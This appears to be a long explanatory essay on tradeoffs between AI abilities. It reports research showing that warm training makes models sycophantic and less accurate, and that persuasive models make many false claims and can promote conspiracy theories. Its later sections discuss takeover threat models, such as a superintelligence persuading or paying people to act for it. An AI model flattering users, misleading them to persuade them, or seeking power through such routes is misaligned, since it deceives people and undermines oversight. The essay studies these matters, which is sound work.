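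Learning both types together works better than learning them separately once the competition between them falls below C. Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that this would happen for speech and text at around 30 billion parameters. They then trained a model of that size on both, and it clearly outperformed the corresponding models trained on only one. Smaller models had shown a tradeoff between speech and text, but in the larger model, learning each helped with the other.

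A much larger study in 2025 also found that a model can cover more languages without doing worse on each if its size and training data grow. Shayne Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 languages. They estimated that doubling the number of languages while keeping performance on each about the same requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much data in total. Each language then needs only 83 percent as much data as before, because the model learns some of what it needs from the other languages.

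If this rule held over three doublings, a model could go from 6 languages to 48 with 1.6 times as many parameters and 4.6 times as much data. Training a separate model of the original size for each group of six languages would take eight times as much of both. But the saving in computation would be small. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so each doubling of languages would multiply it by about 1.18 × 1.66 = 1.96, compared with 2 for separate models.

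Some pairs of languages help each other much more than others. Swedish helps a model learn Norwegian, for example, and Indonesian helps with Malay. Languages with less in common are more likely to compete. Routing can reduce this competition. In 2025 Mustafa Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models on images and text and found that routing improved performance considerably, because different parts of a network could specialise in different media. This supports the view of Goldfeder and colleagues that successful general systems often contain specialists, but it also shows that one system can contain specialists in both images and text.

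### Specialists against general models

Several recent comparisons test whether specialists beat generalists at the specialists' own tasks. OpenAI published one on competitive programming in February 2025. It had trained its general model o1 further in coding and added hand-designed methods for generating, sorting and choosing among thousands of candidate programs. This specialist entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same limits as the human contestants and scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model without these methods, and it scored about 396 points, enough for a gold medal.

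Something similar happened in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind together scored 28 points out of 42, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. Some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 points, working in ordinary language within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour time limit. The comparison is imperfect because this version had received some extra training on mathematical reasoning and the problems were different.

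In both cases the general model was newer and probably built with far more computing power, so generality may still involve a tradeoff. But the results show that a year of general progress can outweigh a specialist's advantage, which means specialists may not stay ahead.

A fairer comparison holds the original model fixed. In 2024 Daniel Jeong and colleagues compared medical language models with the general models they were built from. Given three worked examples before each medical question, the medical models did better in 12 percent of comparisons, worse in 38 percent and about equally well in the rest. Extra medical training often failed to improve performance even in medicine. But these medical models began as general models, and a better training method might have helped them more.

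A broader model also did well in genetics. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, introduced in 2025, predicts many different effects of a DNA sequence, such as how active a gene will be and how a cell will edit the gene's message. In its developers' comparison, it matched or beat the best available models on 24 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of mutations. It can read a long stretch of DNA and make predictions for individual letters, whereas earlier models faced a tradeoff between the two. AlphaGenome is still a specialist compared with a language model, but it covers tasks that used to need several separate systems.

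Specialized programs are still far better than general language models at some tasks. In August 2025, eight general language models played a chess tournament, which o3 won. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, the level of a modest club player. The best chess programs are rated well above 3,000. Language models on their own also can't match AlphaFold at predicting the shapes of proteins. Both tasks suit designs that have little to do with language. Chess programs search millions of positions, and AlphaFold has parts built for representing shapes in space.

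So specialists do best when a task needs its own kind of data or computation and has little in common with other tasks. Mathematics and conversation don't fit that description very well, since the same general models now handle both. Epoch AI describes most leading models as attempts to "do it all", apart from a few that specialise in coding.

### Uneven profiles

A model can be good at many things and still have surprising weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "strange intelligence" for a mixture of abilities far above the human level and others below it, in patterns that we don't see in people. Even within one field, a system may show remarkable insight and also make mistakes that few humans would make. For example, an image classifier that correctly identifies thousands of objects might take a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone changes the picture in ways no human would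 notice.

They warn against judging a system's overall intelligence by one such mistake. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody takes that as proof that people lack general intelligence. Successes call for the same caution, because a high IQ test score may go with many other abilities in people but needn't in a machine that works differently.

An uneven profile within a single model is compatible with the strong common factor in benchmark scores, because the common factor describes differences between models. If every model scored 40 points lower on pictures than on text, they would all have the same large weakness, but the correlation between the two scores would be the same as it would be without the gap.

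Haznitrama and colleagues found a gap of this kind. They gave ten models and a small group of people a game in which players search boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes they have already ruled out. People did almost equally well with pictures and text. Their main difficulty was remembering, and they did better when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models had the full record and still did much worse with pictures than with text. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from pictures alone and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text.

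That result is evidence of a weakness in reading pictures, not of a tradeoff. GPT-5 could do the reasoning that the game required, and nothing in the experiment suggests that its poor vision helps it reason. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise attribute the gaps in AI abilities to limits in data and training and to designs that differ from the brain, and they don't claim that the strengths cause the weaknesses.

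To show a tradeoff, a developer would have to repair a weakness using the best available training method, keep the model's size fixed, and find that a strength declined. The imitation experiment with Qwen3 met only part of this standard, because a better method improved both abilities. The early experiments with speech and text came closer, but the competition they found shrank with scale. The record of leading models also suggests that many weaknesses can be repaired. Krakauer reports that between 2020 and 2025 the best scores rose on every major benchmark in the study, though at different times, and that gains in reasoning didn't lower the best scores for knowledge or coding. Because budgets were also growing, these results can't rule out competition at a fixed size.

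Uneven profiles could persist anyway. Developers have limited money and data, and they have little reason to fix a weakness that customers don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to remain strange as they improve, without passing through a stage where their abilities resemble ours. Haznitrama and colleagues found a little evidence against this. They ranked versions of their tests by difficulty for people and for each model. Eight of the ten models had rankings that were unrelated or opposite to the human one, but the rankings for GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched people's about as well as people's rankings matched each other. These were also the two strongest models overall, though this could be a coincidence because the study included only 11 people and a few types of puzzle.

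## Does making an AI model warmer or more persuasive make it less accurate?

In several recent experiments, researchers made language models warmer or more persuasive and counted how often the models got facts wrong. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether making a model more charismatic weakens its reasoning, but these experiments come close.

### Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They instructed it to preserve every factual detail while validating the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend (the instructions appear in the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes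 them less reliable*). They then trained GPT-4o itself and four openly available models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to imitate the warmer replies.

The original and warm versions of each model answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4 to 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the averages in its main analysis. The researchers also added sentences about the user to the questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately."

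| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warm training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, and the warm model agrees. AI researchers call this kind of agreement sycophancy.

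The training mostly did not reduce general ability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

To check whether any training on these conversations would do the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had smaller and less consistent effects than warm training.

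The cold replies are an imperfect comparison, though, because directness might improve accuracy. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added a more neutral comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using the original replies, warm rewrites, or rewrites whose tone depended on the subject. The table shows their results averaged over the three models. The factual tests cover trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and the empathy ratings are for replies to people seeking counselling.

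| Training | Correct on factual tests | Empathy rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 3.66 |
| Original replies | 59.3% | 3.16 |
| Warm rewrites | 59.8% | 4.26 |
| Tone depends on subject | 59.9% | 3.28 |

All three kinds of training lowered the models' accuracy by about six points. The warm rewrites made the models much more empathetic without lowering accuracy more than the original replies did. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

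This casts doubt on the 7.4-point increase for plain questions, but less on the extra errors when users were sad or mistaken. The factual questions behind this table contained no emotional remarks. Shi and colleagues tested sycophancy separately, but their models sided with the user more than 90 percent of the time even before training, so warmth could not have raised that rate much. It is also unclear why neutral training did harm here when cold training did not. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and mostly different models, and either difference could be the reason.

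The link between friendliness and sycophancy also varies from model to model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared 13 small open models playing agreeable and disagreeable characters. The agreeable characters were clearly more sycophantic in some models, but in others there was no difference or they were less sycophantic.

### Persuasion and false claims

A persuasive model may distort facts to win agreement, as a warm one may, but for a different purpose. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss politics with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.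 They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, with the same later training | +1.8 | Rose |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
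| A newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |

Larger models with the same later training were both more persuasive and more accurate, as one would expect if the two abilities drew on a shared resource that grows with model size. But most of the other changes that increased persuasion reduced accuracy. The drop was largest when the researchers told a model to rely on facts. Under those instructions, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

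The models persuaded people mainly by making a lot of claims. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7 percent were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, and 16 percent were inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations therefore contained about 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones, compared with 4.7 and 0.9 in the average conversation.

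The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. A model that has to produce a new fact every few seconds may run out of facts it can recall accurately. If so, a model that could recall more facts accurately or check its claims might be just as persuasive with fewer errors.

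### Debaters and canvassers

The 2025 experiments showed that these models were persuasive but did not compare them with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, AI models and human persuaders each tried to change a stranger's mind about a British policy in a written conversation.

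All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations. The table shows each group's effect compared with a chat about a nonpolitical topic.

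| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by 1.0 point, a gain that could have been due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

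Much of the AI's lead came from speed. A debater's typical message had 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. This is consistent with how slowly people turn thoughts into words. But even the slowed AI tied with some of the best debaters in the world, so speed alone doesn't explain its performance.

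In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from the same firm competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. Listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Listeners also rated the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

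When the researchers contacted listeners from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They found no lasting effect on donations, whether the persuader was an AI or a human.

In the 2026 experiments, as in 2025, persuasion rose with the number of claims. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. But some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. A model can therefore be more persuasive than a champion debater without being less accurate than people.

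### Capacity, goals or training

After warm training, four of the five models made more errors in conversation but kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that they had the capacity to answer correctly and failed to do so. A lack of capacity could still make some warm or persuasive models less accurate. If warmth and accuracy competed for the same parameters, warm training should also lower those scores, and larger models should lose less. The smallest model's loss of general knowledge fits this explanation.

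Another possibility is that the goal of being warm or persuasive conflicts with the goal of being accurate, because the truth is sometimes unwelcome or doesn't support the speaker's case. If so, errors should be most common when a listener wants to hear something false or the speaker has to defend it. The extra errors with sad or mistaken users fit this prediction.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. About 91 percent of the theories were false. In a later experiment, they told the model to use only accurate arguments. The table shows how far participants' belief in the theories moved on a 100-point scale.

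| Instructions to GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Persuade using only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Sticking to the truth made the model less than half as persuasive when it promoted the theories. It was also slightly less persuasive when it debunked them, but that drop could easily have been chance. Honesty therefore reduced the model's persuasiveness mainly when it argued for something false. The two rows come from separate groups of participants, but the contrast is large.

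A conflict between goals is structural, since a larger model can't make a false belief true. But it applies only when the goals diverge. Suppose that listeners hold a false belief in a tenth of conversations, and in those cases only agreement will please them. If a model agrees with a share s of the false beliefs, then

accurate conversations = 1 − 0.1s,

pleased listeners = 1 − 0.1(1 − s).

A model's accuracy rate and the share of listeners it pleases always add up to 1.9, whatever the model's size. Yet a model that never agrees with a false belief is accurate every time and still pleases 90 percent of its listeners. A more tactful model could please more of them, because some people will accept a correction if it is phrased kindly.

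The errors could also come from crude training rather than from warmth or persuasiveness itself. If so, neutral training should do as much harm as warm training, and a better method should remove the harm. Shi and colleagues' results support the first prediction, at least for plain questions. Both they and Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models by imitation. Learning mathematics by imitation made a model worse at conversation, but reinforcement learning on the same problems did not.

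The three explanations can all be partly true. Crude training may account for much of the accuracy lost on plain questions, and a conflict between goals may account for the additional errors when users are sad or mistaken. A lack of capacity probably matters most in small models.

### Attempts at a remedy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They did not test either idea.

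In a similar experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the same three models on 4,803 examples from subjects that matched their tests. One version was always warm. The other was direct about mathematics, firm when a user was wrong, professional about medicine and warm when someone needed emotional support.

This training did much less damage than the general conversations had. Meta's Llama model kept its original scores for trivia and common misconceptions even when it was trained to be warm everywhere. But training the three models to be warm everywhere lowered their scores by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. When the training matched the tone to the task, those scores changed by −8, +20 and −6 points.

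A conflict between goals would produce that pattern, because the models kept their knowledge but stated it less often. However, the honesty test has only 125 questions, and its scores swung widely between experiments. This experiment also had no neutral-tone version, and its training examples resembled the test questions, which would raise any version's score.

Telling a model to be accurate can make it too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely withheld validation that the user deserved. Instructions to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then withheld deserved validation significantly more often. In a smaller test of four models, instructions that explicitly allowed warmth still caused this problem in two.

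More capable models still show the conflict when they are given only a general instruction to be accurate. The exception, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, became less sycophantic without becoming significantly colder, which suggests that the conflict is avoidable. The models were also never told to find the right balance between correction and validation, so these results don't show the best they can do.

### Charm and mathematics

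The few results on mathematical ability, as distinct from factual accuracy, are mixed. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained did about as well as the originals at school mathematics. Shi and colleagues found that increasingly warm instructions lowered the score of GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from 91.5 to 84.6 percent on the same kind of problem. Instructions to be warm about feelings and direct about facts kept GPT-4o mini within about one point of its original score. But instructions to be warm about everything raised Llama's score from 39.0 to 64.6 percent, possibly because the detailed instructions led it to reason more carefully.

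Warm instructions helped Llama a lot, which suggests that warmth and mathematics aren't in direct conflict. GPT-4o mini's loss looks more like a failure to match its tone to the task. These are school problems, though, and the result might differ for harder mathematics.

Warmth and persuasion in text are only part of charisma. None of these experiments measured humour, voice or physical presence, and the studies of human charisma also counted qualities such as creativity and symbolic language. The canvassers normally work face to face, where they might do better against an AI. People may respond differently to someone they already know and trust.

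To test the stereotype directly, researchers could train some copies of one model for difficult mathematics, some for charm and some for both, using the best available methods and enough training for each skill. They would then test all the copies on new proofs and have people talk to them over several weeks. If the copies trained for both fell short of the specialists, researchers could repeat the experiment with larger models to see whether the gap shrinks.

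## How far above human level could one mind be in many abilities at once?

Kelly thinks intelligence must have a limit because every physical quantity known to science seems to have one, including temperature, space and speed. He asks what evidence we have that the limit isn't us: "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

Even if intelligence has a limit, that limit could be far above the human level. Speed has a maximum, but light travels about 25 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter. Sotala adds that it would be an odd coincidence if the limit were at the human level. Our brains stopped growing because of constraints such as the birth canal and a primate's energy supply, which have no obvious connection to the point where extra intelligence stops being useful. He allows that the returns to intelligence may have been diminishing all along, while still being large enough for selection to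 favour bigger brains.

Humans perform at the maximum possible level in some tasks and far below it in others, so Kelly's question has to be answered separately for each task.

### Where machines already exceed us

An expert in mental arithmetic might take 20 seconds to multiply two eight-digit numbers. A laptop can do more than a billion such multiplications a second, so it is at least 20 billion times as fast. But it can't be much more accurate, because the expert usually gets the right answer too.

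In chess, Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs have ratings of around 3,600, although the two scales are only loosely comparable. If we take the 700-point gap at face value, the rating formula gives Carlsen an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)) ≈ 0.017

per game, or about three draws and no wins in 100 games.

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In October 2017, six months after Kelly's essay, DeepMind reported that a newer version had beaten the one that played Lee by 100 games to none. Yet in 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, another Go program far stronger than any professional, using a trick that a computer search had discovered. A machine can therefore be far better than us at a task on average and still have a weakness that a person can exploit.

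AI models have improved fastest at research mathematics. When FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely difficult problems, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro later that year, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to an OpenAI figure reproduced by the software company Vellum. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2 percent.

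The last two scores are for a corrected version of the test that Epoch AI published in June 2026, so part of the rise may come from removing faulty questions. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 earlier problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 percent of the 20 problems that OpenAI hadn't seen and 25 percent of the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it had learned the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems. That would be better evidence of ability beyond the human level, since a test with known answers can't show how far a model is above the people who wrote it.

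AI models were very weak at ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, in early 2026, but this weakness did not last. People can solve all of the games. In March the best leading model scored 0.5 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The best score was 30 percent in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. OpenAI quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels.

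GPT-6 Astra still did much worse on some other tasks. It scored 63.9 percent on a set of database-migration tasks, up from 42.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post from another company, noze, reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting security flaws, but only 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. Astra also came last in OpenAI's comparison on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. These results are weak compared with Astra's other results or with other models, but without human scores on the same tasks, they don't show that people are better.

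### Why the room above us differs

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives two reasons why even an extremely intelligent machine might have little room to exceed people at a task. The task may be so easy, like tic-tac-toe, that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that no mind can do it well.

Their main example of the second kind is predicting chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast stays useful for

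T = d × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error).

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days and the initial error is 1/32 of the largest tolerable one. The forecast is then useful for ten days. Halving the initial error adds two days, and making it about a thousand times smaller adds only 20. The real gain would be less, because errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Some uncertainty would also remain even with the best possible instruments, because quantum physics prevents perfectly precise measurement.

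Heninger and Johnson put the limit of useful weather simulations at about ten days. In December 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its GenCast system beat the leading European forecast on 97 percent of the measures it tested, at up to 15 days ahead. So the best existing forecasts could still be improved somewhat, but nobody expects a system to predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

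Chaos also leaves some things predictable. We can easily estimate the average rainfall for next July, even though we can't predict which days will be wet. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems, however, the averages themselves change unpredictably.

Missing information can set a similar limit. A commenter on *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* notes that there is only so much anyone can learn from a fixed set of noisy data. If a pollster asks 100 random voters a yes-or-no question and they split evenly, the standard error is

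√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or five percentage points. A cleverer pollster who knows nothing else can't extract a more precise answer from the same 100 replies. To halve the error, the pollster needs 400 voters or some other source of information.

But a more capable mind may be better at finding other sources. Sotala notes that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. The behaviour of individual people might become more predictable in the same way. Simple programs can already judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends can.

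Forecasts of world events suggest that ordinary human performance is some way below the limit. Sotala describes a tournament that scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2, where always answering 50 percent earns 0.5. A forecaster who always gives probability p to the outcome that happens scores 2(1 − p)². The table converts the tournament's results into values of p.

| Forecasters | Score | Equivalent probability on the right outcome |
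|---|---|---|
| Most participants, first year | 0.37 | 57% |
| Best participants, first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Best participants, second year | 0.07 | 81% |

Some of the improvement may not be due to skill, because the questions changed between years. Still, the best participants were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. But accuracy falls toward chance for political events three to five years away. A machine could therefore be much better than most people at forecasting next year's events while having hardly any advantage in forecasting the next decade's.

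Persuasion may have diminishing returns because the listener limits how far any argument can shift their opinion. In written conversations about policy, AI shifted opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for elite debaters. Nobody knows how far the best possible argument would have moved those listeners. If the most it could achieve was 15 points, the AI was already near the maximum, but if it was 50, the AI was far below it.

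Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour impossible to predict, and that this would make it harder for a machine to gain precise, long-term control over a person. That seems plausible, but much persuasion doesn't require such precision. A fundraiser, for example, needs to know which appeal works best on average, and that is often predictable even when each person's response isn't.

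### The case for large gains

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Speed is the simplest route to large gains in many abilities at once. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while they put the maximum for a neuron at about 100 firings a second. Even if it took 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one firing, they calculate, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person:

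1,000,000,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000.

Some neurons can fire several hundred times a second, which would lower the result to a few thousand. Speed would help with both mathematics and charisma. At 10,000 times human speed, a year of thought would take 53 minutes, and if a listener paused for five seconds, the machine would have the equivalent of nearly 14 hours to plan its next sentence.

The calculation concerns what is physically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how much computation it takes to imitate a neuron. Today's language models are much slower than the calculated speed; one that writes 50 tokens a second produces words about 15 times as fast as a person speaks. AISafety.info notes that a machine needs a million times as much computing power to finish a computation in a millionth of the time. An operator with a fixed number of chips may therefore have to choose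 between one very fast mind and many slower ones.

Copying gives a collective superintelligence an advantage that human groups lack. In the forecasting tournament, people in teams beat individuals with similar training by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year. But team members each had to read much of the same material and could share what they learned only as fast as they could write and read. Sotala expects a machine with several streams of attention to avoid much of this duplication. The streams could also use different settings, so a structural conflict inside one copy needn't limit the group as much.

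The third form, better quality of thought, is harder to assess. When people imagine how a situation will develop, they typically work with about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory is limited. Computer models can include tens of thousands of variables. Sotala infers that a machine could combine more considerations than any person, but adds that extra memory wouldn't be enough, because a mind also has to know which considerations are relevant, and that depends on its methods. His argument makes large gains in quality plausible but gives no estimate of their size.

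### The case for caution

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that improvements in AI may become steadily harder to find. He cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. He also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought gains at only a roughly steady rate in areas such as chess and weather forecasting. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects very rapid progress, but he also told Kelly that each new level of ability takes exponential improvements in computing and algorithms.

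But diminishing returns can still leave a large gap. Suppose each doubling of a chess program's speed adds 50 rating points. A program 1,000 times as fast would gain about 500 points and score about 95 percent against the slower one. In the weather example, a thousandfold improvement in precision added at most 20 days of useful forecasts. Returns are logarithmic in both cases, but the faster chess program has an overwhelming advantage over its rival, while useful weather forecasts still don't reach two months ahead.

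Sotala also reports Yudkowsky's observation that human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. That increase in size, along with better organisation, was enough to produce the difference between the two species, so not every modest gain in ability requires an enormous increase in hardware.

The benefits of intelligence also seem to continue throughout the human range. Sotala cites a long study of gifted young Americans. Among participants in the top 1 percent of ability, 3.8 percent of the lowest-scoring quarter had earned patents, compared with 7.5 percent of the highest-scoring quarter. In a group selected as the top 1 in 10,000, 19 percent had earned patents. Schools and ambition may explain part of this pattern, and we can't infer from it what happens above the human range.

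Kelly objects that thinking alone can't solve most scientific problems, and he calls the belief that it can "thinkism". Someone who wants to know how cells age has to wait for cells to age, and even physicists 1,000 times cleverer than ours would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help researchers choose promising experiments, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, and researchers still have to check them against the world.

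Suppose a medical project takes ten years: four years of thinking and six years of experiments that have to be done one after another. A machine that thought 10,000 times as fast as the researchers would finish in six years and about three and a half hours. Thinking even faster would make almost no difference. But a better mind might also choose its experiments more carefully. If it needed only half as many, the project would take about three years.

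The need for experiments also varies between fields. Sotala points out that chess players spend more time studying published games than playing opponents, and that a machine could test its predictions of human behaviour against recorded conversations. Software security and mathematics require little contact with the outside world, while physics probably requires new experiments. Kaura replies to Kelly that people want machines to solve real problems, so they will give the machines data and the means to act.

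This bottleneck therefore limits mathematics and charisma less than medicine. A model that talks to thousands of people a day can quickly learn which opening remarks they like, but it would need 20 years to observe what keeps someone's trust for that long. It might find clues in old letters and biographies, but those aren't controlled experiments.

### Which abilities matter

Kaura counts only the abilities that help a mind predict and influence the world, and adds that a machine could be dangerous even if only a fairly short list of problems were easy for it and impossible for us. Remaining better than machines at other things, such as recognising the smell of a friend's house, need not make us safer.

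Kaura doesn't claim to know exactly which abilities belong on the list. AISafety.info names science, engineering, economic and military strategy, and persuasion. Sotala adds programming and theoretical computer science as good places for an AI to start, because they could help it use its hardware better. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that strong superiority on only "one or two dimensions" might be decisive. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered.

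The example is weaker than it looks because Hernán Cortés had many thousands of Indigenous allies as well as steel and horses, and smallpox killed a large share of his opponents. It still shows that a small force can win by combining a few advantages with other people's help, so persuasion may matter more than its place at the end of a list suggests.

A few abilities are enough only if they can make up for missing ones. Suppose a plan requires research, persuasion and physical work, and its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. A machine with a 90 percent chance at research, 90 percent at persuasion and 20 percent at physical work would succeed about 16 percent of the time. Perfecting its research and persuasion would raise this only to 20 percent. But if it used those skills to hire people with an 80 percent chance of completing the physical work, it would succeed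 about 65 percent of the time.

A machine without hands can pay or persuade people to do physical work for it, provided that they agree to help and nobody stops them. But money and persuasion can't compensate for every weakness. For example, a machine that doesn't notice its own mistakes may hire suitable people and still give them the wrong instructions.

Comparing an AI with humans alone can also overstate its power, because an AI that far exceeds an unaided person might have a much smaller advantage over people with other AIs. Sotala notes that by the time a highly general AI exists, people will have many specialised systems, some of which might detect it or respond to it. A commenter on Kaura's essay expects AIs that share ideas to outcompete a secretive one, and therefore to restrain it. Kaura answers that such cooperation may last only until one of them finds a way to exploit the others,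 and that the group could share a harmful bias. Either outcome seems possible.

### Three forecasts

What a forecaster should expect from future systems depends on which kind of relation holds between their abilities. The earlier square-root model covers budget tradeoffs, and the model with a single setting p covers structural conflict. For abilities that support each other, let x and y again be the resources devoted to each, with

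maths = √x + ½√y,

charisma = √y + ½√x.

The table compares a generalist's maths score with that of a specialist that devotes all of its 100 units to maths. The generalist splits its resources evenly (p = 0.5).

| Relation between abilities | Generalist with 100 units | Generalist with 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Budget tradeoff | 0.71 times the specialist | 7.1 times |
| Structural conflict | 0.5 times | 0.5 times |
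| Mutual support | 1.06 times | 10.6 times |

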